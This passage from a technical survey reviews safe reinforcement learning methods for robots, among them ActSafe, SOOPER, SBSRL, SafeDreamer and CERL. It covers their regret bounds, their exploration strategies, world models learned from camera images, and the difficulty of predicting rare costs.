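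The earlier argument for optimism relied on disappointment, but in corridor A the robot earns exactly what it predicted and learns nothing about B.

The example assumes deterministic policies. A robot that chose its corridor at random could take B in 57% of episodes, because its average cost would be just under 25 even if B cost 40. It would soon discover that B is safe, though it would risk going far over the budget in single episodes.

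### Exploring first and exploiting later

ActSafe, whose safety proof the previous section described, avoids the trap by ignoring the task at first. For a fixed number of episodes, it runs the policy in its safe set that is expected to pass through the most uncertainty:

maximise E[Σₜ ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖] over safe policies and plausible models

It then maximises the task's reward within the enlarged safe set. In the example, it starts with the short look into B, which has an uncertainty of 2 compared with 0.1 for corridor A. Once the data show that B is safe, B becomes available too.

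In the theory of As and colleagues, the safe set grows outwards from an initial set of safe policies. ActSafe adds a policy π if the set already contains a policy π′ with

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d

Here P(π′) is the highest cost of π′ under any plausible model, and D limits how much more π could cost than π′. If gₜ is the difference between the two policies' actions at step t, then, apart from caps on each term,

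D(π, π′) = E[Σₜ (L_c gₜ + T C_max L_f gₜ/ω)]

The first term is the change in the cost of the current step. The second accounts for a different next state, which could change the cost of every later step. L_c and L_f limit how fast the cost and the dynamics change with the action, T is the number of steps, C_max is the maximum cost per step, and ω is the noise.

This definition expands the set very slowly. With T = 1,000, C_max, L_c and L_f all equal to 1, and ω = 0.1, a safe policy with 20 left in its budget adds only policies whose actions differ from its own by about 0.000002 per step. The robot would need a huge number of expansions to get from corridor A to corridor B.

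The theorem about reward covers policies that are reachable in H expansions, with a margin of ε left in the budget. With high probability, ActSafe's final policy earns within ε of the best of these after n episodes, where n is the smallest number that satisfies

n / (Γₙ βₙ⁴) ≥ K(H + 1)T⁶/ε²

Γₙ and βₙ are the information gain and the width of the error bounds, as before, and K collects the remaining constants. Halving ε requires at least four times as many episodes, and doubling the episode length requires at least 64 times as many. For episodes of 1,000 steps, T⁶ alone is 10¹⁸. The theorem proves that a finite amount of exploration is enough, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how much is needed.

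In practice, ActSafe considers every policy whose highest plausible cost is within the budget, whether or not it resembles a known safe policy. As and colleagues describe this set as a subset of the theoretical safe set, but that isn't true in general, because a policy can meet the budget without being close to any policy in the theoretical set. The practical version is still safe if the model is calibrated, but the theorem about reward doesn't directly apply to it.

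### Simple and cumulative regret

Regret is the reward an agent loses by not running the best feasible policy π*. Simple regret counts only the loss of the final policy. Cumulative regret adds up the losses of all N episodes:

Σₙ (R(π*) − R(πₙ))

In the two-corridor example, the best policy earns 20. Three agents would have the following regret over 1,000 episodes:

| Behaviour | Simple regret | Cumulative regret |
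|---|---|---|
| Always takes A | 10 | 10,000 |
| Looks into B 50 times, then takes B | 0 | 600 |
| Looks into B once, then takes B | 0 | 12 |

Simple regret doesn't distinguish between the last two agents. That is acceptable if engineers train a warehouse robot in a test hall and put it to work only after it has finished learning. If the robot learns on the job, however, each look into B delays a delivery, and the operator bears all 50 delays. Neither measure includes harm, which the budget limits separately.

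ActSafe's theorem concerns simple regret. Wendl and colleagues object that such a result allows arbitrarily poor performance during exploration. Any single exploratory episode can indeed go that badly, but the theorem also limits the number of these episodes. If the operator knows the total number of episodes, N, in advance and chooses the tolerance ε to suit it, the theorem implies that cumulative regret, measured against the best reachable policy, grows roughly as N^(2/3). An agent designed for low cumulative regret can improve on this rate, even when N isn't known in advance.

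### One objective with an uncertainty bonus

SOOPER learns the task while it explores. It trains its exploring policy in the mean model to maximise

E[Σₜ γᵗ (r̃ₜ + λ‖σₙ(sₜ, aₜ)‖)]

where λ‖σₙ‖ is a bonus for uncertainty and r̃ₜ is the task's reward with one change. An imagined rollout ends wherever the prior policy would take over in reality. At that point, the agent receives the lowest total reward that the prior policy could earn from there under any plausible model.

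Ending the rollout replaces the cost constraint, so the agent can use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with no Lagrange multiplier. This works because actions that would trigger a handover lead only to the prior policy's modest reward. Suppose the prior policy turns round and takes corridor A. A rollout that enters B ends when the robot is about to go too far to turn round within the budget, and it earns 8 in total. With the bonus, entering B is worth 8 + 2λ and taking corridor A is worth 10 + 0.1λ, so the robot enters B if λ is above about 1.05. As the uncertainty shrinks, rollouts get further into B before they end, and eventually they reach the goal.

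Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER's cumulative regret after N episodes is at most proportional to

Γ^(7/2) √N

where Γ is the information gain for about N log N steps. If Γ stayed constant, the bound would grow as √N, like DOPE's. But Γ also grows, and each doubling multiplies the bound by 11. The bound grows more slowly than N only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). This holds for the common squared exponential kernel, but not for every kernel that models rougher functions.

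The proof also requires the prior policy to incur no more cost than the best policy from any state. This is stricter than being safe from the start of an episode. A prior policy that stops the robot would fail the condition, because a robot stopped inside a hazard incurs a cost at every step, while a better policy would drive out. If the condition fails, Wendl and colleagues expect SOOPER to find only the best policy it can reach safely while using this prior policy as a fallback.

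The theoretical bonus is far too large to use because it contains the factor exp(D²/2s²), where D is the greatest distance between two actions and s is the standard deviation of the prior policy's random actions. For a car with two controls that range from −1 to 1, and s = 0.5, this factor is about 9 million. Wendl and colleagues instead tried several values of λ on a pole swing-up task. Cumulative regret was lowest at an intermediate value, since the agent explored too little with small bonuses and neglected the task with large ones. The choice of λ mattered less as training went on.

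### A minimum amount of information

SBSRL has no bonus. In each episode, it picks the policy with the highest reward under the mean model, subject to its joint safety constraints and to

E[Σₜ ‖σₙ(sₜ, aₜ)‖] ≥ m

where m is the minimum total uncertainty that the policy must encounter. If the policy with the most reward already meets this minimum, the constraint changes nothing. With m = 1 in the two-corridor example, corridor A falls short at 0.1, so the robot has to look into B. It doesn't matter how the reward compares with the uncertainty, whereas SOOPER's λ has to be large enough to make up for the lost reward.

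The constraint also provides a stopping rule. When no safe policy reaches the minimum, the model must be accurate for all of them, so the agent stops exploring and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this happens within the smallest number of episodes n that satisfies n ≥ KΓ³/ε², where K is a constant that depends on the task. The final policy's reward is then within ε of that of the best policy in a certain reachable set. Like ActSafe's guarantee, this is a bound on simple regret, but with the stopping rule the operator also knows when the robot has finished learning.

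A policy counts as reachable if the agent could gradually change an initial safe policy into it, with every policy in between staying within a slightly reduced budget. This definition can exclude good policies. A fast car may be able to pass an obstacle safely on the left or on the right, but a policy halfway between the two drives straight into it. A robot may avoid this problem if it can slow to a halt, change direction and speed up again.

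The theory sets the minimum at

m = εω/(2GTβₙ)

where G is the highest reward or cost of a step. With ε = 1, ω = 0.1, G = 1, T = 100 and βₙ = 6.5, m is about 0.00008 for the whole episode, so the agent would go on exploring until hardly any uncertainty remained. Vignola and colleagues treat m as a setting to tune and usually keep it fixed. If m is too high, no safe policy can reach it and the agent stops exploring early. If it is too low, learning takes more episodes.

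### Tests with Gaussian processes

In their first experiments with ActSafe, As and colleagues had it swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with limits on the pendulum's speed and the cart's position. The agent explored for ten episodes without a task and then used its model to plan the swing-up. It incurred no cost while exploring. A version that planned with the mean model did incur cost, as did OPAX, an agent that seeks uncertainty without a cost limit. However, ActSafe earned less reward than either of them on these tasks.

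Vignola and colleagues ran SBSRL on the same two systems with five random seeds. It met the budget in every episode and came close to the best possible reward, while a version that applied the cost limit only to the mean model exceeded the budget in both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL also learned faster than two versions of ActSafe that explored for three and five episodes before starting the task. This supports combining exploration with the task, but the pendulum is only one small problem, and the result depends on how well the researchers tuned m and the length of ActSafe's exploration.

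### Tests from camera images

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of RSSMs, the type of latent world model used in the Dreamer agents, and added a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement to the predicted cost. They trained ActSafe, LAMBDA, CPO (a model-free method) and a version of SafeDreamer on three Safety Gym tasks with the Point robot and a cost budget of 25. Each method trained for 5 million steps, including the warm-up described earlier. Over ten seeds, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the others, although LAMBDA earned slightly more reward.

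Exploration may not explain this difference, because at least part of the improvement in safety comes from ActSafe's log-barrier optimiser. This optimiser adds a penalty that rises steeply as the estimated cost approaches the budget. When As and colleagues replaced it with LAMBDA's augmented Lagrangian, ActSafe exceeded the budget during training despite the warm-up.

Exploration clearly mattered when reward was hard to find. In versions of the three tasks with little reward, ActSafe earned much more than an agent that pursued only the task's reward. ActSafe exceeded the budget once, in the goal task. As and colleagues also tested it on a pole swing-up task from RWRL, a benchmark that adds safety limits to standard control problems. The agent earned reward only when the pole was upright and the cart was near the centre. ActSafe did better than agents that explored at random, pursued only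 reward, or added an uncertainty bonus to reward.

The safety limit even helped in this task. ActSafe solved it after exploring for 1 million steps, while OPAX failed after 1 million and succeeded after 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, the limit kept ActSafe in a smaller region, where it found the reward sooner. But sparse rewards are hard to find even without a cost limit, so these tests don't separately test the problem in the two-corridor example, where the agent knows about the reward and lacks only evidence of safety.

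### Tests that start from a prior policy

In their main tests, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policies under altered dynamics and then continued training under the correct ones. They used five tasks from RWRL, Safety Gym and a simulated race car, with five seeds each. They compared SOOPER mainly with SAILR, which also switches to a fallback policy, and with two standard constrained algorithms, CRPO and a primal-dual method. SOOPER and these methods all started from the same prior policy.

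The researchers recorded each method's highest cost during training, averaging each measurement over 128 episodes. Only SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks. On each task, its reward was similar to or higher than that of any other method that stayed within the budget.

In another experiment, the prior policy was learned from a fixed dataset of 2 million transitions from PointGoal1, the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task. All the methods again started from the same policy. SOOPER stayed within the budget and got more reward than the others.

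Further experiments tested parts of SOOPER separately. When imagined rollouts no longer ended at a handover to the prior policy, costs remained high on the pole swing-up and race car tasks, because the exploring policy received no signal that it was triggering handovers. With these endings, handovers became rarer during training. A version that kept the handover rule but learned from costs with CRPO was also safe, but it learned more slowly and achieved less reward. This suggests that SOOPER's safety comes mainly from the handover rule, while its objective improves reward.

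The prior policy also guides learning. Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal in PointGoal1 from 0.3 to 0.15 and gave SOOPER a prior policy trained on the larger goal. SAILR started from the same policy but used a simple braking manoeuvre as its fallback. It met the budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Agents that trained their exploring policies from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes, whichever fallback they used.

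Vignola and colleagues compared the neural version of SBSRL with SOOPER and MBPO, a model-based method without added pessimism, on five simulated tasks. The offline runs that initialised SBSRL also supplied the prior policies and fallback critics for SOOPER and MBPO. SBSRL stayed within its budget and got more reward than the competitors that were safe, while MBPO exceeded the budget on some tasks. The ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL papers share several authors at ETH Zurich, so these comparisons are not independent tests of the methods.

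### Learning on a real race car

SOOPER and SBSRL have both learned on a remote-controlled race car, in a task like the one used to test SPiDR. The cost of hitting a tyre in the car's way was the kinetic energy of the collision. The car received 60 commands a second, and delays in the motors and the motion-capture system made it harder to control.

Wendl and colleagues started SOOPER from a prior policy trained in a physics simulator and ran the experiment with five seeds. The car's average cost stayed within the budget throughout training, and by the end the car earned roughly twice the prior policy's reward. The result was similar when they instead trained the prior policy on 25,000 recorded transitions from the real car. They tested no other method on the car, so these experiments show that SOOPER can safely improve a real robot's policy, but not that it does so better than simpler methods.

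After training SBSRL offline on recorded data, Vignola and colleagues ran it for 75 episodes with three seeds. The cost budget was 15, enough to allow light contact with the tyres. SBSRL earned more reward than its initial policy and stayed within the budget. A version that started with the same model and critics but applied the limit only to the critics' average estimate incurred higher costs. This comparison tests pessimism about cost. It doesn't show whether the minimum amount of information also helped, because they didn't run the car without it.

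## Safe agents that plan in latent world models from pixels

The race car in these experiments got its position from a motion-capture system. An agent with only a camera must work out from images where it is, how fast it is moving and where the hazards are before it can predict any cost. A 64-by-64-pixel colour image consists of 12,288 numbers. No single image shows speed or anything outside the camera's view, so the latent state has to combine information from many images.

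### The recurrent state-space model

Most of these agents use the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), introduced in 2019 with the planning agent PlaNet. The Dreamer agents have since trained policies in it. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's parts for a safe agent. Let xₜ be the image at step t and aₜ the action.

| Part | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent state | hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) | Remembers earlier images and actions |
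| Encoder | draws zₜ from q(z; hₜ, xₜ) | Adds what the new image shows |
| Predictor | draws ẑₜ from p(z; hₜ) | Guesses zₜ without seeing the image |
| Three heads | estimate xₜ, rₜ and cₜ from (hₜ, zₜ) | Reconstruct the image and predict reward and cost |

The latent state is the pair (hₜ, zₜ). The recurrent state hₜ is a deterministic function of the past, while the stochastic state zₜ lets the model represent several possible outcomes. For example, when a robot is about to turn a corner, the predictor can assign a 30% chance to a hazard around the corner and 70% to open floor. In SafeDreamer, which Huang and colleagues built on DreamerV3, zₜ consists of 48 variables with 48 possible values each.

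In the real environment, the encoder corrects the latent state with every new image. An imagined rollout has no images, so the model relies on the predictor.

### The training loss

For each recorded step, SafeDreamer's world model minimises

0.1 · KL(q ‖ sg(p)) + 0.5 · KL(sg(q) ‖ p) − ln P(xₜ) − ln P(rₜ) − ln P(cₜ)

The last three terms are the negative log probabilities that the heads assigned to the image, reward and cost that occurred. If the cost head predicted a 10% chance of contact, its term is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3 if contact happened and −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.1 if it didn't. The image term makes the latent state keep enough detail to reconstruct the image.

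The first two terms compare the encoder's distribution q with the predictor's distribution p. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose one latent variable records whether a hazard lies ahead. The predictor gives this a 50% chance, and the encoder, with the image, gives it 90%. The divergence is then

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

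Both terms have this value, but they train different networks, because sg ("stop gradient") means that a distribution is treated as fixed during training. The first term moves the encoder towards the predictor, which makes latent states easier to predict. The second moves the predictor towards the encoder, which makes predictions more accurate. The second has five times the weight, presumably because an encoder that moved too readily could make its latent states predictable by ignoring the image.

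No term measures how little data the model has about a situation. The divergence measures how much an image differed from the model's prediction, but only after the robot has reached that situation.

### Training a policy on imagined costs

SafeDreamer starts its 15-step rollouts from latent states inferred from recorded images. If V is the cost critic, the estimate of future cost at step t is

Cₜ = cₜ + γ[(1 − w)V(sₜ₊₁) + wCₜ₊₁]

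and at the last step it is simply V. With w = 0.95, the estimate relies mostly on the costs along the rollout but mixes in some of the critic's opinion at every step. The same estimate is also the critic's training target.

This mixture can understate a cost that the model has predicted. Suppose the only contact comes at the tenth step and the critic hasn't learned about it, so V is 0 everywhere. With SafeDreamer's discount factor of 0.997, the estimate at the first step is (0.997 × 0.95)⁹ ≈ 0.61. An accurate critic would give 0.97.

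The policy maximises the corresponding reward estimate plus a small bonus for random actions, minus the same augmented Lagrangian penalty that LAMBDA uses. SafeDreamer starts the multiplier λ at 0.01, far higher than LAMBDA does, so cost can influence its policy earlier.

### SafeDreamer's three variants

SafeDreamer can use its model to plan at decision time, to train a policy in the background, or both. Its planner, like CAP's, uses the constrained cross-entropy method. It considers 500 sequences of 15 actions in each of six rounds. If enough sequences pass a cost test, it chooses among those.

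| Variant | What picks the action | Cost critic | Multiplier λ adapts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRP | Planner | Not used | No multiplier |
| OSRP-Lag | Planner | Used to rank sequences that pass | Costs of real episodes |
| BSRP-Lag | Policy trained in the background | Used to train the policy | Costs of imagined rollouts |

OSRP ranks the passing sequences by reward alone. OSRP-Lag subtracts λ times the estimated long-term cost, with λ capped at 0.1, so it can choose a route that leaves the robot in a safer position after 15 steps. Its controller for λ follows Stooke and colleagues, but the printed formula sums increases in cost, whereas theirs sums the excess over the budget. This is probably an error, because that part of λ could never fall as printed.

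No variant did best on every task. In PointButton1, where obstacles move, OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag, perhaps because it replans as they move. In PointPush1, the best way to move the box is to wedge the robot's head into a gap in its side. BSRP-Lag learned to do this, but the planners had difficulty. Huang and colleagues suggest that such precise manoeuvres are hard to find when planning over a limited number of short sequences. In PointGoal2, which has more obstacles, OSRP-Lag's cost critic made it more conservative than OSRP.

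### The scaled cost test

The planner must compare a 15-step prediction with a budget for a whole episode. SafeDreamer does this by assuming that the predicted cost will continue at the same rate:

estimated episode cost = (predicted cost over the rollout / 15) × episode length

One predicted contact in 15 steps scales to 1/15 × 1,000, or about 67 per episode. This exceeds a budget of 25, even though an actual episode with one contact would be far below it. A sequence passes only if its predicted costs total less than 0.375 over the rollout, so the planner rejects any sequence in which a contact is predicted with high confidence.

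The exact figure depends on whether the episode length in the formula counts environment steps or decisions. The published settings repeat each action four times, so an episode of 1,000 environment steps has 250 decisions. If the formula counts decisions, one contact scales to about 17, which is within a budget of 25 but over the budget of 2 that Huang and colleagues used for their image-based experiments. They avoided a budget of 0 because the cost model predicts small positive costs even in safe places, so the planner would reject every sequence. A budget of 2 over 1,000 steps allows predicted costs to average up to 0.002 per step.

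The test is strict within the planning horizon but doesn't count any cost beyond it. A sequence that drives the robot at full speed toward a hazard it will hit at step 16 has a predicted cost of zero. Huang and colleagues added the Lagrangian version because a hazard may lie beyond the planning horizon. Unlike SOOPER's handover rule, the test also doesn't count the cost already incurred. An agent that has incurred no cost all episode still isn't allowed to use any of its budget on a shortcut, and one that has already exceeded its budget faces the same test.

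For tasks with sensor readings instead of images, SafeDreamer calculates costs from the reconstructed observation. This avoids the cost head's small errors, which makes a budget of zero workable.

### What the latent state has to keep

SafeDreamer can only avoid hazards that its latent state represents. When Huang and colleagues removed the image term from the loss in PointGoal1, reward rose more slowly and cost did not fall. Reward and cost give the model two numbers per step to learn from, and cost is usually zero. The image term trains it to represent where objects are even when the robot touches nothing.

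In PointGoal2, a larger stochastic state led to a larger reduction in cost. The state has more to encode in a crowded scene, and if it is too small, it may omit a small hazard that hardly affects the reconstruction. These ablations identify a source of error that no margin on the predicted movement would cover. However, they measure the policy's cost, so they don't show directly how much the cost predictions improved.

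### A strict budget and a margin for uncertainty

SafeDreamer constrains its model's predicted cost but adds no pessimism about epistemic uncertainty. It uses a single world model and treats a predicted cost of 0.01 the same way whether the model was trained on ten thousand similar images or none. Lowering the budget from 25 to 2 leaves less room for small errors everywhere, but it doesn't protect against an unfamiliar hazard whose predicted cost is zero, because zero is below any positive budget.

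LAMBDA accounts for epistemic uncertainty by taking the highest cost over five posterior samples. CERL, from *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024), replaces the posterior samples with an ensemble. It evaluates the policy separately in each model and uses the highest total cost. Unlike LAMBDA, it doesn't take the highest reward, so it has no deliberate optimism to encourage exploration.

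CERL also enforces its constraint differently. Its log-barrier optimiser maximises

R + η log(d − C)

where C is the highest cost and η sets the strength of the barrier. (The paper prints a minus sign before η, which would suit a problem where R is minimised.) The weight on cost is the slope of the barrier, η/(d − C). With a budget of 25 and η = 5, this weight is 0.25 at a cost of 5, 1 at a cost of 20, and 5 at a cost of 24. A Lagrange multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded its budget, while the barrier pushes back before that. The optimiser also takes smaller steps near the limit, so that one update doesn't carry the policy across it. The barrier has no value once C reaches d, so the method needs a safe policy to start from.

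As and colleagues tested CERL on the three Safety Gym tasks with the Point robot, using camera images, extra obstacles and a budget of 25. They compared it with LAMBDA and CPO over 5 million steps and five seeds. Only CERL stayed within the budget throughout training. The other two took about 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes, to get within it. LAMBDA ended with slightly more reward than CERL in the goal task, and both agents with world models outperformed CPO.

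This is good evidence that an agent can learn from images without a long unsafe phase, at least on average, since the figures are medians over the seeds, estimated from ten test episodes at a time. It is weaker evidence about pessimism, because LAMBDA is pessimistic too. As and colleagues believe that the optimiser played a crucial role, and ActSafe's later failure without a log barrier supports this view. They also acknowledge that the optimiser's theoretical assumptions are hard to satisfy in practice.

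### Starting from recorded data

FOSP trains its world model and policy on recorded data, then fine-tunes both in the real environment. To limit errors where the world model has little data, it stays close to recorded actions instead of measuring disagreement between models. Cao and colleagues use an ensemble of latent dynamics models only in a version of DreamerV3 that they built for comparison, where disagreement lowers the predicted reward. That agent ignores cost, so the comparison does not test pessimism about cost. Its average cost after fine-tuning was about 170 per episode.

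FOSP combines three methods:

1. It trains a separate value network on recorded actions only, so the agent never asks what an untried action is worth. The loss weights an error four times as much when the critic's value is above the network's estimate as when it is below.
2. It learns a function u between 0 and 1 that estimates whether the robot can stay in, or get back to, states from which it can avoid harm. Where u is near 1, the policy pursues reward subject to a cost penalty. Where u is near 0, it only tries to reduce cost.
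3. During fine-tuning, it freezes the offline policy and trains a new one beside it. Each policy proposes an action, and the agent picks between them at random, favouring the one with the higher estimated reward.

The uneven weighting in the first method may add some hidden caution to its cost estimates, since Cao and colleagues say they train the cost values in the same way. If half the recorded actions in a state lead to a cost of 0 and half to 10, the average is 5, but the weighted estimate v satisfies 4(10 − v) = v, which gives 8. This margin depends on how much cost varies between recorded actions, so it doesn't shrink as data accumulate. The third method has no such caution, because it chooses between the two proposals without using their costs.

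In five image-based Safety-Gymnasium tasks, Cao and colleagues trained FOSP for 1 million steps on 600 recorded trajectories, 200 each from a safe, an unsafe and a random policy. After 500,000 steps of fine-tuning, its average cost was 0.54 per episode and its average reward was about 16. SafeDreamer, trained and fine-tuned on the same schedule, had a cost of 1.01 and a reward of 12.5. Fine-tuning wasn't always safe at first, as in PointGoal1, where FOSP's cost rose from 1.5 to 3.4 in the first 20,000 steps before falling to 0.3 after 100,000.

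When Cao and colleagues used only safe recorded trajectories, the resulting policy had high reward and high cost. The data contained no costs, so the model predicted zero cost everywhere, and the policy drove through hazards. The members of an ensemble trained on the same data would probably all have predicted zero too. With only unsafe trajectories, both reward and cost were low. Adding random trajectories to the safe ones lowered the cost.

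Cao and colleagues also trained a robot arm to reach a target without touching obstacles, using 200 trajectories a person had recorded by remote control. They then changed the shape of the obstacles, the shape of the target, or the number of obstacles. In 20 tests of each change, the arm hit something in 50%, 50% and 60% of attempts respectively before fine-tuning, and in 30%, 40% and 30% afterwards. Even the lower rates are far from the near-zero costs in simulation.

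### A latent model without imagined rollouts

An agent can also use a latent model only to interpret its observations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) introduced Safe SLAC, whose latent model learns to predict the next image, reward and cost. Safe SLAC infers latent states from recorded images and trains its critics and policy on the real transitions between them, without ever generating rollouts from the model.

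Without imagined rollouts, errors in predicted movement can't build up over them, which removes one way to underestimate cost. The cost critic still learns by bootstrapping, though, and Hogewind and colleagues found it too biased to set the Lagrange multiplier λ. When they used the critic's estimates to update λ, the agent failed to learn safe policies, and standard corrections for critic bias didn't help. They instead update λ from the cost of real episodes, as OSRP-Lag does.

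Safe SLAC ended training within the budget of 25 on five of six Safety Gym tasks. On the sixth, DoggoGoal1, the four-legged robot slightly exceeded it. Tripling the learning rate of λ made the robot much safer but lowered its reward. Safe SLAC doesn't need posterior samples or rollouts, so it trained for a million steps on PointGoal1 in 10 hours and 14 minutes, compared with 13 hours and 20 minutes for LAMBDA on the same hardware. However, it gives up the main advantage of a world model because it can't simulate collisions and has to learn about them by colliding in the environment.

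### Comparing a plan with the policy

SafeDreamer's planner needs a fixed budget, and *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) shows why it is hard to choose. Their agent, SPOWL, plans only three steps ahead. If the planner allowed one contact in every three steps, an episode of 200 steps could contain about 70. Limits low enough to prevent this, such as 0.01, greatly reduced reward. Adding the cost critic's long-term estimate made the planner too strict early in training. The policy was still unsafe, so the estimates were high, nearly every plan exceeded the limit, and the agent hardly explored.

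SPOWL compares each plan with its current policy instead of with a fixed limit. It runs the policy in the model several times and averages the predicted reward and cost. A plan qualifies only if it earns at least that reward at no more than that cost. If the policy averages a reward of 12 and a cost of 3, a plan with a reward of 14 and a cost of 2 qualifies. A plan with a reward of 20 and a cost of 5 fails because its cost is too high, and one with a reward of 11 and a cost of 0 fails because its reward is too low. Before acting, the agent uses its critics to compare the plan's first action with the policy's, and carries out the planned action only if it is at least as good in both reward and cost.

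An error that affects every estimate equally cancels out in this comparison. If the model underestimates all costs by 2, the plans and the policy still rank in the right order, whereas a fixed limit would accept unsafe plans. But the comparison doesn't guarantee a low absolute cost, because when the policy is unsafe, an equally unsafe plan can qualify. The absolute cost depends on how the policy is trained, and SPOWL trains it using an augmented Lagrangian with a limit of 0.1 on estimated future cost.

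SPOWL is partly pessimistic. At each step of a plan, it uses the highest cost predicted by an ensemble of cost models, but it averages its ensemble of cost critics and has only one dynamics model. It estimates the cost of the policy's rollouts the same way, so disagreement among the cost models counts against a plan only where it exceeds the disagreement along the policy's own path. Latyshev and colleagues also tried taking the highest value among the critics. When they used this maximum in the critics' training targets, the critics overestimated costs and the solutions got worse. Using it to train the policy generally made the agent safer, but in PointGoal2 and PointPush1 it lowered reward without improving safety.

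The agent doesn't reconstruct its observations. Its loss requires only that the predicted latent state match the next encoded one, and that both support predictions of reward, cost and value. Adding reconstruction lowered reward and did not improve safety. This seems to contradict SafeDreamer's ablation, but Latyshev and colleagues tested SPOWL only on sensor readings, which already give the distance to each type of obstacle. With images, the model has to learn that a small blue patch is a hazard, and reconstruction trains it to represent the patch before the robot has touched a hazard.

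After 5 million steps in PointGoal1, SPOWL's average cost was 1.5 per episode, but its cost rate over training was 0.0133, or about 13 per 1,000 steps. In PointGoal2, it ended with a reward of 13.7 and a cost of 4.8, while SafeDreamer, also using sensor readings, had a reward of 5.2 and no cost. Latyshev and colleagues list violations early in training as a limitation.

### Uncertainty about the current state

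A camera image reveals only part of the state, so Hogewind and colleagues describe the agent's problem as a constrained partially observable Markov decision process. The limit on expected cost is the same as in a CMDP, but the best policy may depend on the whole history of observations and actions, which the latent state has to summarise.

Suppose the robot is pushing a large box that blocks its view. In 30% of layouts there is a hazard behind the box, and driving through it incurs a cost of 10, so the expected cost is 3. Five world models trained on thousands of layouts would all predict this, so their disagreement is zero and an uncertainty penalty adds nothing. The zero penalty is correct because the models have learned how the environment works. The remaining uncertainty is about which layout the robot is in, and the robot can resolve it by moving to the side to see behind the box, whereas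 more training data wouldn't help.

If the robot can see every hazard but has never driven on this type of floor, it needs experience of the floor, and looking around won't help. An uncertainty penalty is meant for this case.

LAMBDA would be too cautious about the box because it takes the highest cost from five random rollouts. There is an 83% chance that at least one rollout reveals a hazard behind the box, so the cost estimate averages 8.3 instead of 3.

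Partial observation may explain some apparent failures of learning. In PointPush1, both Safe SLAC and LAMBDA stayed safe but earned little reward, while agents with full sensor readings earned much more. Hogewind and colleagues attribute the low reward to the box, which hides the surroundings while the robot pushes it. SafeDreamer did well on this task with a forward and a rear camera view. The extra view may have helped, though SafeDreamer differs from the other two agents in many other ways.

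The recurrent state can make up for some of what the camera misses. Cao and colleagues tested FOSP in tasks where objects gradually fade from view, so the robot has to remember where they were, and FOSP kept its cost near zero during fine-tuning. But memory only covers what the robot has already seen. Huang and colleagues cite as a sign of SafeDreamer's predictive ability that its model, given 25 frames and a list of actions, predicted crates that had not yet appeared. Since the layout is random, the predicted positions of those crates could only have been guesses.

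The encoder can also misidentify objects that are clearly visible. When Cao and colleagues moved FOSP from PointGoal1 to a version of the task that looked different but had the same robot dynamics, it failed to recognise the goals and the dangerous areas, and fine-tuning didn't solve the problem. An ensemble that predicts only the next latent state would start every rollout from the same mistaken state, so if the encoder represented a hazard as open floor, all the members could predict that a path through it was safe.

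## Learning to predict rare costs

A world model can represent a hazard correctly and still predict no cost there, because its cost predictor learns from unsafe steps and the agent's memory contains few of them. An agent that just meets the usual cost budget of 25 per 1,000 steps is unsafe on 2.5% of steps. With SafeDreamer's budget of 2, it is unsafe on only 0.2%, so a predictor that always predicted "safe" would be right 99.8% of the time.

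The shortage gets worse during training. According to As and colleagues, LAMBDA's data become less balanced as the agent improves and meets fewer unsafe states. Hogewind and colleagues train Safe SLAC's latent model on batches of 32 sequences of 10 steps, drawn uniformly from memory. If 2.5% of the stored steps are unsafe, a batch contains eight unsafe steps on average. At 0.2%, the average is 0.64, and more than half of all batches contain none.

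Rare costs are harder to predict from camera images, because the latent state may omit a small hazard. A hazard of 4 by 4 pixels covers only 0.4% of a 64-by-64 image, so omitting it barely affects the reconstruction loss. The cost loss doesn't correct the omission until the robot has touched such a hazard.

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a cost classifier for a simulated ant robot in a C-shaped maze recognised only 20–30% of hazardous states after an initial 30,000 steps. The classifier needed about 500,000 steps to become competent, as measured by its F1-score. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hazards found, so a classifier that always predicts "safe" scores zero.

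### Agreement about unseen hazards

Suppose a robot has never touched a vase. Every recorded step near a vase has a cost of 0, so all five networks in an ensemble can fit the data by predicting a cost of 0 even for touching one. If they do, their predictions don't differ, so an uncertainty penalty adds nothing at any scale, and the highest of the five predictions is still 0.

The networks in an ensemble may not disagree about collisions until one has been recorded, because until then none of them has a collision in its training data. If each of five networks trains on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement as in PETS, each has a 37% chance of missing a single recorded collision. There is an 89% chance that the collision is in some of the networks' samples but not others, so their predictions will probably disagree.

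A Gaussian process's variance doesn't depend on the recorded costs, so its cost estimate for touching a vase would remain uncertain even if every cost so far had been zero. In their theory, Wendl and colleagues add a margin to learned costs based on this kind of uncertainty estimate. If an ensemble supplies the estimate and all its members predict zero, the margin disappears.

A long run without collisions can also leave a substantial risk undetected. If the true risk of a collision near a vase were 0.3% per step, an agent would still have a 5% chance of taking 1,000 independent steps there without one. Over another 1,000 steps, the expected cost would be 3, which exceeds SafeDreamer's budget.

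A Lagrange multiplier can't make up for a predictor that misses the cost of unsafe actions, either. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) shows this with a one-step example. The multiplier grows without limit in response to the real cost, but it multiplies a predicted cost that doesn't distinguish the unsafe action from a safe one, so the policy never learns which action to avoid.

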